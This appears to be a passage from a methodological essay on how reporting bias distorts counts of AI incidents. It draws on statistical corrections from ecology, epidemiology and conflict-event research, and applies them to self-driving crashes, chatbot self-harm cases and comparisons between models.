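Abraham and colleagues made this adjustment for self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them to report their mileage. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database was roughly flat, while the number per million miles drifted downwards. They take this as a sign that the number of incidents reflects more driving rather than more danger. The evidence for a decline is weak, since chance alone would produce a trend at least that steep about 27% of the time. Even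 a clear decline would only show that $h \times \pi$ had fallen, which could happen without any improvement in the cars if reporters lost interest in minor robotaxi accidents.

### Koalas near roads

Ecologists have the same problem with animal sightings. Many of their records come from hikers and motorists who reported what they saw, and nobody noted where people looked and found nothing. *Finite-Sample Equivalence in Statistical Models for Presence-Only Data* (Fithian and Hastie, 2013) gives the example of koala sightings in Australia, which cluster near roads and cities. That probably has more to do with where people go than with where koalas live.

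They describe sightings as a thinned Poisson process. If $\tilde\lambda(z)$ is the number of koalas per square kilometre at location $z$, and $s(z)$ is the chance that someone reports a koala there, then the density of sightings is

$$\lambda(z) = \tilde\lambda(z) \times s(z)$$

This is the same equation as the one for AI incidents, with land area as the exposure. Ecologists have the advantage of being able to measure that area from a map.

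If the chance of a report is the same everywhere, the sightings show where koalas are relatively common, but not how many there are. Ecologists can learn something even if the chance varies, as long as the features of the landscape that affect reporting are different from those that affect koalas. Suppose they know that elevation affects koalas but not reporting, and that distance from a road affects reporting but not koalas. They can then find the effect of elevation by comparing places that are equally far from a road but at different elevations. They can't find out from sightings alone whether koalas avoid roads.

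An analyst of AI incidents would therefore want the model property to be like elevation. In a hypothetical group of eight equally used chatbots, four have passed a safety test. Each chatbot that failed causes 1,000 harms, and each that passed causes 741. The press reports 4% of harms from famous chatbots and 1% of harms from obscure ones, whatever their test results. Three of the four that passed are famous, compared with one of the four that failed.

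The chatbots that passed would average about 24 records each and the others 17.5, so the safer group would look worse. But among famous chatbots, those that passed would have about 30 records each and those that failed 40. Among obscure ones, the counts would be about 7 and 10. Before rounding, both comparisons give the true difference of 26%. They would still do so if fame also affected how much harm a chatbot caused, because each compares chatbots that are equally famous.

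The comparison fails if the test result affects reporting. If passing raised the reporting probability by 65% at each level of fame, a famous chatbot would have 49 records if it passed and 40 if it failed. Adjusting for fame would not correct this.

The properties that researchers care most about also affect how closely people watch a model. Developers advertise capability scores, the release of a model's weights is public, and a bad safety result gives journalists a reason to look for victims. Incident counts would be better suited to studying a change that outsiders don't know about, such as an unannounced adjustment to a chatbot's safety filter, because nobody watches a model more closely in response to a change they haven't noticed. The developer would have to reveal the date of the change later, and the new filter would have to leave the remaining harms about as newsworthy as before.

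The property must affect harm but not reporting, which is the reverse of the usual exclusion restriction. As with Heckman's model, analysts can't confirm this assumption from the data. Fithian and Hastie also warn that adjustment can leave some of the bias, or occasionally make it worse, if the analyst gets the form of the relationship wrong and the features are correlated. This is an obvious risk when adjusting for fame, because no single number measures how closely the press watches a company.

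Hefley, Tyre and colleagues (2013) developed a more direct correction for sightings of whooping cranes, a rare bird, in *Nondetection sampling bias in marked presence-only data*. Their method treats unseen flocks as missing data. They point out that the sightings contain no information about the chance of detection, $\pi$, which has to come from a separate dataset. Each record is then given a weight of $1/\pi$. In the earlier example, each record for the first chatbot would count as 50 harms and each record for the second as about 30, which recovers the totals of 1,000 and 741.

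The method worked well on simulated sightings when it used estimated detection probabilities, and ignoring detection gave poor results. But weighting makes the method's results less precise, especially when some detection probabilities are very low. Each model's weight must also reflect its own detection probability. An analyst who assumed a 2% detection probability for both chatbots would weight every record by 50 and conclude that the second had caused 1,221 harms.

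### Tuberculosis in Brazil

Epidemiologists often work with counts that are too low everywhere. Brazilian law requires every case of tuberculosis to be reported, but some cases never reach the national system. In *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2019) set out to estimate the true number of cases in each of 557 small regions from 2012 to 2014.

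Their model has one equation for disease and another for reporting. The disease equation includes unemployment, urbanisation, crowded housing and the share of indigenous people. The reporting equation includes the share of patients who start treatment within a day, as a sign of how well the local surveillance programme works. Recorded cases are Poisson with a mean of $\pi\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the expected number of true cases and $\pi$ is the probability that a case is recorded. As with AI incidents, a high $\lambda$ with a low $\pi$ fits the recorded counts exactly as well as a low $\lambda$ and a high $\pi$ with the same product.

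To choose between them, Stoner and colleagues used outside information, the World Health Organization's estimates that Brazil detected 91%, 84% and 87% of its cases in the three years. They turned these figures into a *prior distribution*, which describes what they believed about reporting before they looked at the counts. For a region with average treatment delays, this distribution was centred on about 88%, with 95% of the probability between roughly 70% and 96%.

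With this prior, Brazil could be missing tens of thousands of cases a year, by the model's estimate. Cases were about two-thirds as likely to be reported in regions where few patients started treatment promptly as in regions where nearly all did.

They also tested the method on simulated counts with known answers. A prior centred on the wrong value did little harm to the estimates if it was wide enough, but a narrow one produced ranges that too often missed the true value. Knowing that some of the counts were complete improved the estimates more than narrowing the prior did. When they put the variable that affects disease in the reporting equation and the variable that affects reporting in the disease equation, the model did worse than one with no variables.

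Stoner and colleagues therefore suggest leaving a variable out if there is serious doubt about which equation it belongs in. This is sensible if the goal is to estimate the number of cases. In an analysis of AI incidents, though, the doubtful variable would usually be the model property under study, and an analyst who left it out could not estimate how it relates to harm.

Nobody has an estimate for AI harms comparable to the World Health Organization's figures for tuberculosis, and an overall reporting rate would not be enough to show which model is more harmful. In the example of the two chatbots, the database holds about 44 records of 1,741 harms, an overall rate of 2.55%. If an analyst knew that rate exactly and applied it equally to both chatbots, the 20 and 24 records would imply 784 harms from the first and 957 from the second. These estimates fit the records, the total harm and the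 overall reporting rate, but they reverse the true ranking of the chatbots.

The Brazilian study could estimate the effect of unemployment because it assumed that unemployment affects how common the disease is but not how often cases are reported. The World Health Organization's figures mainly helped set the overall level of the estimates.

### Watching for longer

Incident databases grow every year, so it would help if repeated observation could separate harm from reporting. Mottier, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Temporal Replication and Partial Pooling to Improve Practical Identifiability*, studied the same problem in animal sightings. They first show that even one year of data is sometimes enough to separate the number of animals from the probability that a sighting is reported, because a probability can't exceed 100%. If that probability follows an S-shaped logistic curve, it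 must flatten as it approaches the limit, while the number of animals can keep rising. In principle, an analyst can use the flattening to tell which part of the pattern comes from reporting.

But the curve hardly bends when reporting is rare. One more unit on the logistic scale multiplies a reporting probability of 80% by 1.15, one of 2% by 2.63, and one of 0.2% by 2.71. If the curve didn't bend at all, the factor would always be 2.72. An analyst who tried this with AI incidents would rely on the small gap between 2.63 and 2.72, and on the assumption that reporting follows a logistic curve. The estimates of public bank losses depended similarly on the shape of a reporting curve.

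Mottier and colleagues then simulated up to 20 years of sightings, mostly with low reporting probabilities. Animal numbers depended on two features of the landscape, and reporting depended on where the observers were. The researchers estimated the effects of all three factors fairly well, and better with more years of data. The overall number of animals and the overall reporting probability were much harder to estimate, and errors in one tended to offset errors in the other.

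Extra years of data improved the estimates of those levels only with *partial pooling*. This method assumes that each year's level of reporting comes from a common distribution, so estimates for years with little information also use data from the other years. Most of the gain came within the first five to ten years. Without pooling, some estimates were off by more than 100%, and their 95% ranges contained the true value less than half the time.

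Mottier and colleagues also applied the method to 15 years of sightings of coypus, large South American rodents that have invaded southern France. To measure how many people were looking, they counted records of birds, mammals, reptiles and amphibians in the same places. Estimated coypu abundance was higher in warm areas and near water, as expected. The yearly estimates of abundance and reporting were uncertain and generally moved in opposite directions. The abundance estimates also often differed sharply from those produced by fitting each year separately. The researchers conclude that repeated observation helps but does not replace independent data.

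The simulations recovered the slopes because the landscape features affected only the animals and the observers affected only the reporting. If a safety score affects both harm and reporting, and reporting is rare, each year of AI incident records provides another estimate of $\beta + \gamma$. After 20 years, the analyst would have a very precise estimate of the sum, 0.2, but still couldn't separate $\beta$ from $\gamma$.

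The coypu study's measure of observers is still worth borrowing. An analyst could measure the attention each chatbot gets by counting all news stories about it, on any subject. Abraham and colleagues tried something similar with 296 deepfake incidents, adjusting the counts for Google searches for "deepfake" and for the popularity of eight open-source tools. The adjusted counts jumped in March 2022, while the raw counts surged only in 2023.

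That result is hard to interpret, because people also search for deepfakes when one has just hurt somebody. Adjusting for searches may remove the effect of real harm along with the effect of publicity. Adjusting for news stories about a chatbot would have the same problem, because some of those stories would be about harm it had done.

### When a stable bias cancels

Trends seem to offer a way round the problem. Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparisons between two periods are more reliable than the estimates for either period, because stable biases cancel out. The reasoning is easy to check:

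$$\frac{N_2}{N_1} = \frac{E_2}{E_1} \times \frac{h_2}{h_1} \times \frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1}$$

If the reporting probability is the same in both periods, the last fraction is 1, whether that probability is 50% or 0.5%.

The FBI received about 42,000 complaints in 2024 about a kind of cryptocurrency investment scam that it associates with AI-generated media, and about 62,000 in 2025. According to surveys from 2005 to 2017, only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. Multiplying the complaints by about 20 gives roughly 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025. Those totals depend heavily on the 4.8% figure, but the increase of nearly 50% is the same whatever share of victims complained, as long as that share didn't change between the two years.

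The surveys are too old to show whether it did. If publicity about deepfakes raised the share from 4.8% to 7.1%, the number of victims did not increase.

The same argument applies to correlations with a model property. Suppose the slope of records on safety scores falls from 0.2 one year to 0.1 the next. If $\gamma$ hasn't changed, $\beta$ must have fallen by 0.1, so higher scores have become a better guide to lower harm. The analyst can conclude this without knowing $\beta$ or $\gamma$. But this shows only how the relationship changed, and models with higher safety scores could still be causing more harm than the others in both years.

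Mengesha and colleagues add the condition that the method of measurement stays fixed. One of their own sources shows how easily this condition can fail. Verizon, an American telecoms company, publishes an annual count of data breaches that other organisations help to compile. Its count for large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while the count for the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues think the fall probably reflects noise and changes in who contributed data.

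Using a fixed method does not keep the reporting probability constant in a news-based database. Editors could apply the same rules to every submission for ten years and the probability could still change greatly, because it also depends on whether victims suspect AI, whether lawyers take their cases and whether journalists are still interested in the subject. The probability cancels only if these factors stay the same or their changes balance out.

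### An incident index for insurers

Reporting is likely to change as AI spreads. More public attention leads people to report more incidents, which makes harm seem to grow with use. But as AI becomes routine, each failure is less newsworthy and so less likely to be reported. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe both effects in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, and suspect that the second is much stronger in the AI Incident Database.

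Their report is the most ambitious attempt so far to measure AI incidents relative to use, as road deaths are measured per mile driven. For incidents, they averaged four series, each measured relative to its 2023 level where data allowed: generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits about generative AI, and two combined series of enforcement figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. For use, they averaged the numbers of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text models processed, and business spending on model access, which they counted twice.

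Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose to 3.77 times its starting level and the usage index rose to 19.26 times, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues say this suggests that AI systems are becoming more reliable per unit of use, though they call the conclusion directional rather than definitive.

The 80% fall is in $h \times \pi$, harm per use multiplied by the reporting probability. It could reflect an 80% fall in either one while the other was stable, or a fall of about 56% in each. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting is growing, which would make the true improvement smaller than the index implies.

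The ratio still fell clearly in 44 of 45 recalculations that each left out one or two series. This is good evidence that no single odd series produced the decline, but it doesn't rule out a bias that several series share. News stories and lawsuits, for example, both depend on somebody noticing a failure and thinking it worth pursuing.

The ratio fell most in the comparison that relies most on the press. Incidents in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled while business spending on access to models grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar dropped to 8.7% of their 2023 level. For reporting to explain the whole drop, an incident would have to be less than one-eleventh as likely to be reported as in 2023. Limited time could cause even this seemingly extreme change in two years. If the database's few regular contributors and its editors only have time for about twice as many incidents as in 2023,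 the count can only double, however much harm occurs. Business spending is also a poor measure of exposure here, since most of the incidents involve consumers.

Company records give a different result. The only comparison within one company is between OpenAI's enforcement figures and the number of messages sent to ChatGPT. Between 2024 and 2025, the enforcement figures grew 5.1-fold and messages grew 5.8-fold, so enforcement per message fell by only about 12%. The enforcement figures are biased in the other direction, because a company that spends more on detection finds more violations, and they include harms that the company prevented. The real improvement could therefore be larger.

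Use has clearly grown faster than recorded incidents. Some harms have probably also become rarer per use, as the falling rate of bad answers from ChatGPT about self-harm suggests. How much of the 80% comes from safer systems is unknown, because the index doesn't measure what share of harms was reported.

A change in reporting rates over time can also distort comparisons between models, because newer models tend to be more capable. Suppose the probability that an incident is reported falls by 40% a year for every model, and each year's new models are one unit more capable than the last year's. An analyst who pooled several years of new models would find about 40% fewer records per use for each extra unit of capability, even if capability had no effect on harm. Comparing only models in use during the same year would remove this error, because the change affects them all equally. Differences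 in attention would still affect the comparison, and a newly launched model usually gets more than its share.

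## How far do reported incidents depart from fuller records?

Incident counts alone show only the combined effect of harm and reporting. A more complete record of the same harms would separate the two, because dividing a model's reported count by its complete count gives its reporting probability.

Hardly any kind of AI harm has a fuller record to compare with reported incidents. Self-driving cars come closest, since California requires companies that test them to report their collisions. For chatbots and self-harm, researchers have used company figures to build a rough substitute. In the most direct test, which comes from outside AI, a political scientist compared news reports of insurgent attacks with military records.

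### Self-driving cars in California

Abraham and colleagues compared the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) with California's collision reports, month by month, from January 2019 to February 2025. They describe this period as 85 months, but the dates span 74. The AIID had 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123.

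News can lag behind events, so they also shifted one series against the other by up to six months in either direction. The highest of the 13 correlations was 0.199, at a lag of two months. None was statistically significant, and picking the best of 13 makes the match look better than it is. If the two series were unrelated, at least one of 13 independent attempts would reach 0.199 more than a third of the time.

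Abraham and colleagues then sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the level and trend of the counts. The phases from the AIID and the collision reports matched in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa ($\kappa$), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062.

That low value is partly due to how the phases are defined. Any month without an incident falls into a phase called "no evidenced occurrence", which covers 46 of the AIID's 85 months. California's series has no such months, so those 46 could not match. Even if all the other months had matched, $\kappa$ would have been only about 0.40.

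### What random reporting would look like

The correlation of 0.123 also needs to be compared with what random sampling would produce. Even if the database held a random sample of crashes, the monthly counts would not correlate perfectly, because small samples are noisy.

Let $D$ be the number of crashes in a month, with an average of $\mu$ and a variance of $d\mu$. The ratio $d$ is 1 if crashes follow a Poisson distribution with a constant average, and higher if some months are really more dangerous or busier than others. Suppose each crash has the same chance $p$ of entering the database, and let $N$ be the number that do. Then

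$$\text{Cov}(N,D) = p\,d\mu \qquad\qquad \text{Var}(N) = p^2 d\mu + p(1-p)\mu$$

The first part of the variance of $N$ comes from real changes in the number of crashes, and the second comes from the lottery. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the expected correlation:

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{pd}{pd + 1 - p}}$$

| Share of crashes reported | $d = 1$ | $d = 3$ | $d = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
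| 1% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Abraham and colleagues had 75 AIID incidents and 793 California collision reports, so $p$ is roughly 0.1. National figures suggest a similar share. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 crashes of automated vehicles in federal records for 2024. The AIID series never exceeded four incidents in a month, so it could have included at most 48 that year, or 9% of the federal count.

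The variance of California's monthly counts isn't published. Counts spread evenly between 0 and 22 would have a $d$ of about 4, so 3 is a reasonable guess. If $d$ is 3 and $p$ is 0.1, purely random reporting would give a correlation of about 0.5. Noise from small counts could explain more than half of the gap between 0.123 and a perfect correlation.

It probably doesn't account for all of it. If the months are independent, a 95% interval around 0.123 runs from about −0.09 to 0.33, which excludes 0.5. A $d$ of 1 would lower the benchmark to 0.32, just inside the interval, but counts that reached 22 in some months probably varied more than a $d$ of 1 implies.

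A difference in scope could explain the rest. California's reports cover collisions of autonomous test vehicles in that state. The AIID series also includes incidents in other states and incidents with Teslas, whose drivers are supposed to supervise them. Some of its incidents aren't crashes. The three incidents rated most severe include one about the Waze navigation app during a wildfire and another about allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

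Suppose only half of the AIID's incidents are crashes of the kind California registers, and the other half vary independently of them. With the same $p$ and $d$, the expected correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.27, which is inside the interval. If only a quarter are such crashes, it falls to 0.14, almost exactly what Abraham and colleagues found. Small counts and mismatched scope could therefore produce the whole result, even if journalists had no preference for any kind of crash.

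The comparison is evidence that monthly AIID counts are a poor guide to monthly crashes, but weaker evidence that reporting is biased. Counts over longer periods would be a better guide. Suppose there are about ten crashes a month, $d$ is 3, and the real rises and falls last for whole years. If each crash independently had a 10% chance of being reported, the correlation between the two sources' annual totals would be about 0.86. But the sources overlap for only about six years, so an analyst would have about six points from which to estimate that correlation.

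### When the crashes stopped

One episode suggests that attention does not always rise and fall with the number of crashes. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged the person about 20 feet, and the company suspended its operations. Cruise had been reporting six to eight collisions a month to California, but after the suspension it reported almost none.

The AIID series shows no such fall. Its level was 0.37 standard deviations higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to a surge in press coverage, but it is small enough to be due to chance. Still, someone using only the AIID would not have learned that one of the state's two largest sources of reported collisions had nearly disappeared.

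An algorithm that looks for lasting shifts in a series also found differences between the two records. It found five shifts in California's reports and three in the AIID's, and only two coincided. The AIID had no counterpart to California's shifts in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023. But the AIID series has fewer than one incident in a typical month, and even an unbiased sample that small would miss many shifts.

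### Months are not models

All of these figures describe changes over time. An occurrence correlation compares models, and the two can come apart completely.

Suppose one company's cars have 500 crashes over several years and another's have 300. If the database records 10% of each, it holds about 50 and 30 incidents and ranks the companies correctly, even though the correlation between monthly records and monthly crashes might be only 0.5. If it instead records 2% of the first company's crashes and 10% of the second's, it holds about 10 and 30 and ranks them in the wrong order, however closely each company's monthly records follow its crashes.

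A comparison by company would be more relevant than one by month. California's reports make this possible, and Abraham and colleagues have already divided the 793 collisions by manufacturer. But Waymo and Cruise account for most of the collisions. Their reporting rates could be compared with each other, though two companies are far too few to estimate how reporting varies with a property of the driving software.

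### Chatbots and self-harm

The second comparison does not use an official register. In the search for self-harm cases described earlier, Mengesha and colleagues found 2 matching AIID entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

They also estimated that conversations in which US users sought support about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million. Matching AIID incidents grew sixfold while these conversations grew threefold, so the harm rate calculated from AIID counts doubled.

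Their estimate of the harm itself suggests the opposite trend. They put the number of conversations with an undesired answer at about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. That number grew by a factor of about 1.7, much less than exposure did, so the harm rate would have fallen to about 0.56 of its 2024 level.

The estimate comes from multiplying and dividing a series of figures. In January 2024, for example, ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users and about 75% of web traffic to the main generative AI services. Dividing 140 million by 75% gives about 187 million users across all services. About 18% of ChatGPT's users were American, so if the same share applies to the other services, about 34 million of the 187 million were American.

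OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among 34 million people, that is about 50,000 a week, or roughly 220,000 conversations a month if each person has one a week. If 60% of the answers were undesired, about 130,000 conversations that month included an undesired answer. Mengesha and colleagues repeated the calculation for every month of both years, filling gaps in the user figures by linear interpolation.

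Many of these steps are uncertain. OpenAI measured the 0.15% rate near the end of the period, and nobody knows whether it was the same in early 2024 or on other companies' chatbots. One person may have several such conversations in a week, and a conversation that lasts for weeks is counted more than once.

Most of these errors change the harm and exposure estimates by the same proportion, so they cancel when harm is divided by exposure. The estimated harm rate is the share of undesired answers, averaged over the year with more weight on months with more users. It is 60% for 2024 and about 33% for 2025. If the true share of users in such conversations were 0.30% throughout, the harm and exposure totals would both double and the rate would stay the same.

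The fall to 0.56 therefore depends almost entirely on the shares of undesired answers, which come from OpenAI's evaluations of its own models. OpenAI gave some results only as a graph or as relative changes, so Mengesha and colleagues had to make simplifying assumptions to convert them into percentages. OpenAI published no results for models before GPT-4o, so the figure for early 2024 is extrapolated from later results.

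The largest extrapolation is from ChatGPT to every other chatbot. Suppose the others had not improved and still gave undesired answers 60% of the time in 2025. ChatGPT had a little over 60% of the market by then, so the overall rate would still have fallen, to about 0.7 of its 2024 level instead of 0.56. The rate could not have doubled on this measure, because 60% of answers were already undesired and doubling would have taken it to 120%.

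Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be off by up to a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by up to a factor of 1.5, as rough 95% limits. Their method then gave a weight of 58.6% to exposure rising while the harm rate fell, 9.8% to both rising, and 31.6% to the case being unclassifiable. Under the same assumptions, the 95% interval for the ratio of the later harm rate to the earlier one is about 0.18 to 1.7.

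This interval is probably too wide, because they drew the errors in harm and exposure independently. They calculated harm by multiplying exposure by a share of bad answers, so an error in exposure would carry over into harm and largely cancel.

### Which incidents to count

The AIID count also depends on what an analyst includes. Both matches from 2024 concerned individual suicides. Of the 12 from 2025, six concerned individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thinking, three concerned safety tests in which researchers had provoked bad answers, and three were general accounts of the problem. The table shows how the choice of what to count changes the conclusion, and also includes the OECD's monitor (AIM).

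| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Implied change in harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID, all matches | 2 | 12 | 2.0 times |
| AIID, individual cases | 2 | 6 | 1.0 times |
| AIM, all matches | 8 | 77 | 3.2 times |
| AIM, individual cases without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 1.0 times |
| Estimated undesired conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 0.56 times |

The two databases agree once only individual cases are left, but they agree on a harm rate that did not change. Both counts are also too small to firmly rule out stable reporting. If the true number of reportable cases had grown only 1.7 times, in line with the estimated number of conversations, and the chance of a report had stayed the same, a split at least as lopsided as 2 and 6 would still occur about 37% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 2 and 12 about 6% of the time.

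The AIID and the estimate also measure different outcomes. An AIID entry about an individual usually involves a death or an injury, while the estimate counts bad answers, most of which probably had no such result. If OpenAI's changes mainly improved answers to people who were unlikely to act on them, bad answers per conversation could fall while deaths per conversation did not. Determining whether the AIID or the estimate is the better guide to severe harm would require a complete register of deaths.

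If the estimate is right and the difference in outcomes doesn't matter, the number of AIID matches per million undesired conversations rose by a factor of 3.6, from 0.8 to 3. For individual cases, it rose by a factor of 1.8. Growing public interest in the subject could explain such an increase. Families had begun to sue chatbot companies, and each lawsuit gives journalists a named victim and a set of documents.

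### Mobile phones and violence

The most important problem for model properties is that a property can affect both harm and reporting. Neither AI comparison isolates this problem, but political scientists have studied a close equivalent.

In 2013, Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach reported that mobile-phone coverage increased political violence in Africa. They had reason to expect this, because phones help armed groups coordinate. But their data on violence came from news reports, and phones also help witnesses reach journalists. In the notation of the previous section, coverage could have a $\beta$, a $\gamma$ or both.

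Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, used a military dataset from Afghanistan that contains almost all insurgent attacks, and coded which of them had appeared in the international news. By comparing attacks within this dataset, Weidmann could directly measure how cellphone coverage affected whether an attack was reported.

Attacks in areas with phone coverage were more likely to make the news, and this held across different versions of the analysis. Weidmann then estimated the effect of phone coverage on violence. Coverage seemed to increase violence in the data on attacks reported in the news, but it had no effect in the military records. In the published abstract, Weidmann is slightly more cautious and attributes the apparent effect "partly" to higher reporting rates.

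Military records are also incomplete, because soldiers record only the attacks they know about. If they patrol more in areas with phone coverage, the military data would share some of the news data's bias. The true effect of coverage would then be lower than the estimate from military data, so this bias would not support the positive effect found in the news data.

For a related study, Weidmann used Significant Activities, a database that US and Coalition forces compiled. According to an article in Good Authority, he matched its incidents from 2008 and 2009 with events that the Uppsala Conflict Data Program had extracted from international news. An analyst of AI incidents would need to do the same kind of matching, since a complete list of harms is of little use for measuring $\pi$ unless someone can tell which of them the incident database contains.

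The effect of phones may also differ between wars. Shapiro and Weidmann, in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, found that expanding the mobile network reduced insurgent violence in Iraq between 2004 and 2009. They point out that phones make it easier for residents to inform on insurgents and for armies to intercept calls. A result from Afghanistan therefore can't establish what phones did in Africa, where no comparable military record existed.

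### A test without a fuller record

Weidmann proposed a test for the same bias in the African data, based on the assumption that very deadly attacks make the news with or without a phone network, while small ones often go unreported where there is no phone coverage. If phone coverage affects only reporting, its apparent effect on violence should shrink as attacks become deadlier. An analyst therefore estimates the sum of the two slopes, $\beta + \gamma$, at different levels of severity and expects $\gamma$ to approach zero for the deadliest attacks.

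Weidmann sorted the attacks by number of deaths and estimated the effect of coverage within a window that slid from the least to the most deadly. The effect declined as the attacks became deadlier, which suggested that reporting bias accounted for much of what Pierskalla and Hollenbach had found.

Hollenbach and Pierskalla (2017) replied in *A Re-Assessment of Reporting Bias in Event-Based Violence Data*. Their appendix shows that the test's result depends on which death toll the analyst uses. The Uppsala data give a "best" and a "high" estimate for each attack. Sorting by the high estimate produced the decline that Weidmann found, but sorting by the best estimate did not.

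The order is fragile partly because many attacks are tied. For 2008, the best estimate gives 161 attacks with no deaths and 164 with one. The high estimate also leaves many ties, with 189 attacks at one death and 136 at two. Hollenbach and Pierskalla broke the ties at random 250 times, and the best and high estimates still led to different conclusions.

They also had three years of data, so they could see how violence changed within a place as it gained coverage. In most of those analyses, the effect of coverage stayed the same or grew as the number of deaths rose, which is the opposite of what reporting bias should produce.

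In another check, Hollenbach and Pierskalla argued that phones should make the least difference to reporting near a capital, because journalists already watch that area closely. If reporting bias explained the result, the apparent effect of phone coverage should be strongest far from the capital. The estimates weakly suggested the opposite. They concede that their expectation would be reversed if phones improved reporting more in cities.

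Finally, Hollenbach and Pierskalla added simulated attacks to areas without phone coverage to make up for shortfalls of different sizes, and re-estimated the effect of coverage 1,000 times for each size. Weidmann's Afghan results suggest that phone coverage raises the chance of a report by about 7 percentage points. If the news reports 57% of attacks in covered areas and 50% in uncovered areas, the uncovered areas have about 88% of the records they would have had with coverage.

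In the three-year data, the effect was still positive in 97% of simulations where the news had covered 85% of the attacks, and in 86% of those where it had covered 75%. The second figure fell to 66% when the researchers scattered the missing attacks at random instead of favouring places where violence was more likely. They concluded that reporting bias could seriously threaten their finding only if African news coverage was as patchy as Afghanistan's.

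However, a simulation counts as support for the original finding as long as the effect stays positive, even if accounting for the missing attacks shrinks it by nine-tenths. The simulations show that reporting bias probably didn't create the whole effect, but they provide much less evidence about whether its original size was right.

The Afghan result is more convincing than either interpretation of the African data because Weidmann could see which attacks the news had missed. The African data had no such record for comparison, and two careful analyses of the same events reached different conclusions after a small change in how deaths were counted.

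Croicu and Kreutz (2017), in *Communication Technology and Reports on Political Violence*, used the precision of each event's recorded date as another indirect measure of how much information was available. They tested whether events in Africa had more precise dates when they occurred close to communication networks. An analyst of AI incidents could similarly check whether records about famous models are more likely to give an exact date or a model version. A difference would suggest that famous models receive closer attention, but it would not show how many harms are missing from the records.

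Weidmann's severity test could also work for AI incidents if enough of them were severe and raters could grade them reliably. The self-driving incidents meet neither condition. The ratings that Abraham and colleagues used put 33 of the 75 incidents at "negligible", 39 at "minor", 3 at "substantial" and none at "severe". At least two fatal crashes, one involving a Tesla in 2016 and one involving an Uber test car in 2018, were rated below "severe", probably because the ratings measure the effect on national security or society more than physical injury.

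The test has another weakness for model properties, because using it means attributing any decline in the effect to reporting. A safety filter might prevent minor harms better than severe ones, and the link between safety scores and harm would then weaken at high severity even in a complete record.

### Size and direction

The phone studies give the best idea of how large a distortion uneven reporting can cause. The effect of a 7-percentage-point rise in the share of attacks recorded depends on the starting point. A rise from 50% to 57% adds 14% to the number of recorded attacks, while a rise from 21% to 28%, which would produce the 75% in the most extreme simulations, adds a third.

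Distortions of that size matter when comparing AI models. In the earlier example of two chatbots, the one with the higher safety score caused 26% fewer harms. If its harms were 35% more likely to be reported than the other's, the two chatbots would have about the same number of reported harms. The more extreme of the two phone figures comes close to a distortion of that size.

The chatbot comparison suggests that reporting can shift much further within a year. An increase by a factor of 1.8 to 3.6 in the share of incidents reported would hide or nearly hide a halving of the harm rate. But this range is based on a handful of incidents, and it describes a change over time. Two chatbots in use during the same year would share much of that change, so reporting could differ far less between them.

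The direction of the departure is harder to predict than its size. Phone coverage led to more reports in Afghanistan, and self-harm involving chatbots seems to have become more likely to be reported as the subject attracted attention. Trout and colleagues suspect that AI incidents as a whole have become less likely to be reported. Both could be right, since reporters can take an interest in a newly prominent harm while losing interest in familiar ones.

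An analyst therefore can't apply a correction factor for one kind of harm to another, or even assume that both need correcting in the same direction.

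## Do comparisons between kinds of harm escape the reporting problem?

Reporting errors can cancel out in the type association, because it concerns which kinds of harm a model causes rather than how many harms. If they do, an analyst doesn't need a correction factor.

The two models in the table are invented. Model A causes one case of self-harm for every four privacy harms, so its odds of self-harm are 0.25. Model B causes equal numbers of each, so its odds are 1. Dividing B's odds by A's gives an *odds ratio* of 4.

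| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy harms | 400 | 200 |
| Self-harm cases | 100 | 200 |
| Privacy harms in the database | 4 (1%) | 4 (2%) |
| Self-harm cases in the database | 10 (10%) | 40 (20%) |

Suppose a case of self-harm is ten times as likely as a privacy harm to reach the database, because few people notice privacy harms. Suppose also that model B is better known than model A, which doubles the reporting probability for both kinds of harm. An analyst who had only the records would calculate that the odds of self-harm versus privacy harm are 2.5 for A and 10 for B. Both figures are ten times too high, but the ratio between them is still 4, which is correct.

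### Why the errors cancel

The odds ratio survives because each reporting probability in the example is the product of two factors, one for the model ($m$) and one for the kind of harm ($k$):

$$\pi_{mk} = a_m \times b_k$$

Each model's factor multiplies both of that model's counts, so it cancels in the odds. The factor for the kind of harm changes both models' odds by the same proportion, so it cancels in the ratio of those odds. Exposure also cancels, because doubling the same sort of use doubles both counts.

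The same reasoning works for a property with many values, such as a safety score. In the earlier analysis of incident counts, the records gave only the sum of two slopes, $\beta$ for harm and $\gamma$ for reporting. If each kind of harm has its own slopes, with $s$ for self-harm and $p$ for privacy, the log odds that a record concerns self-harm change with $x$ at the rate

$$(\beta_s - \beta_p) + (\gamma_s - \gamma_p)$$

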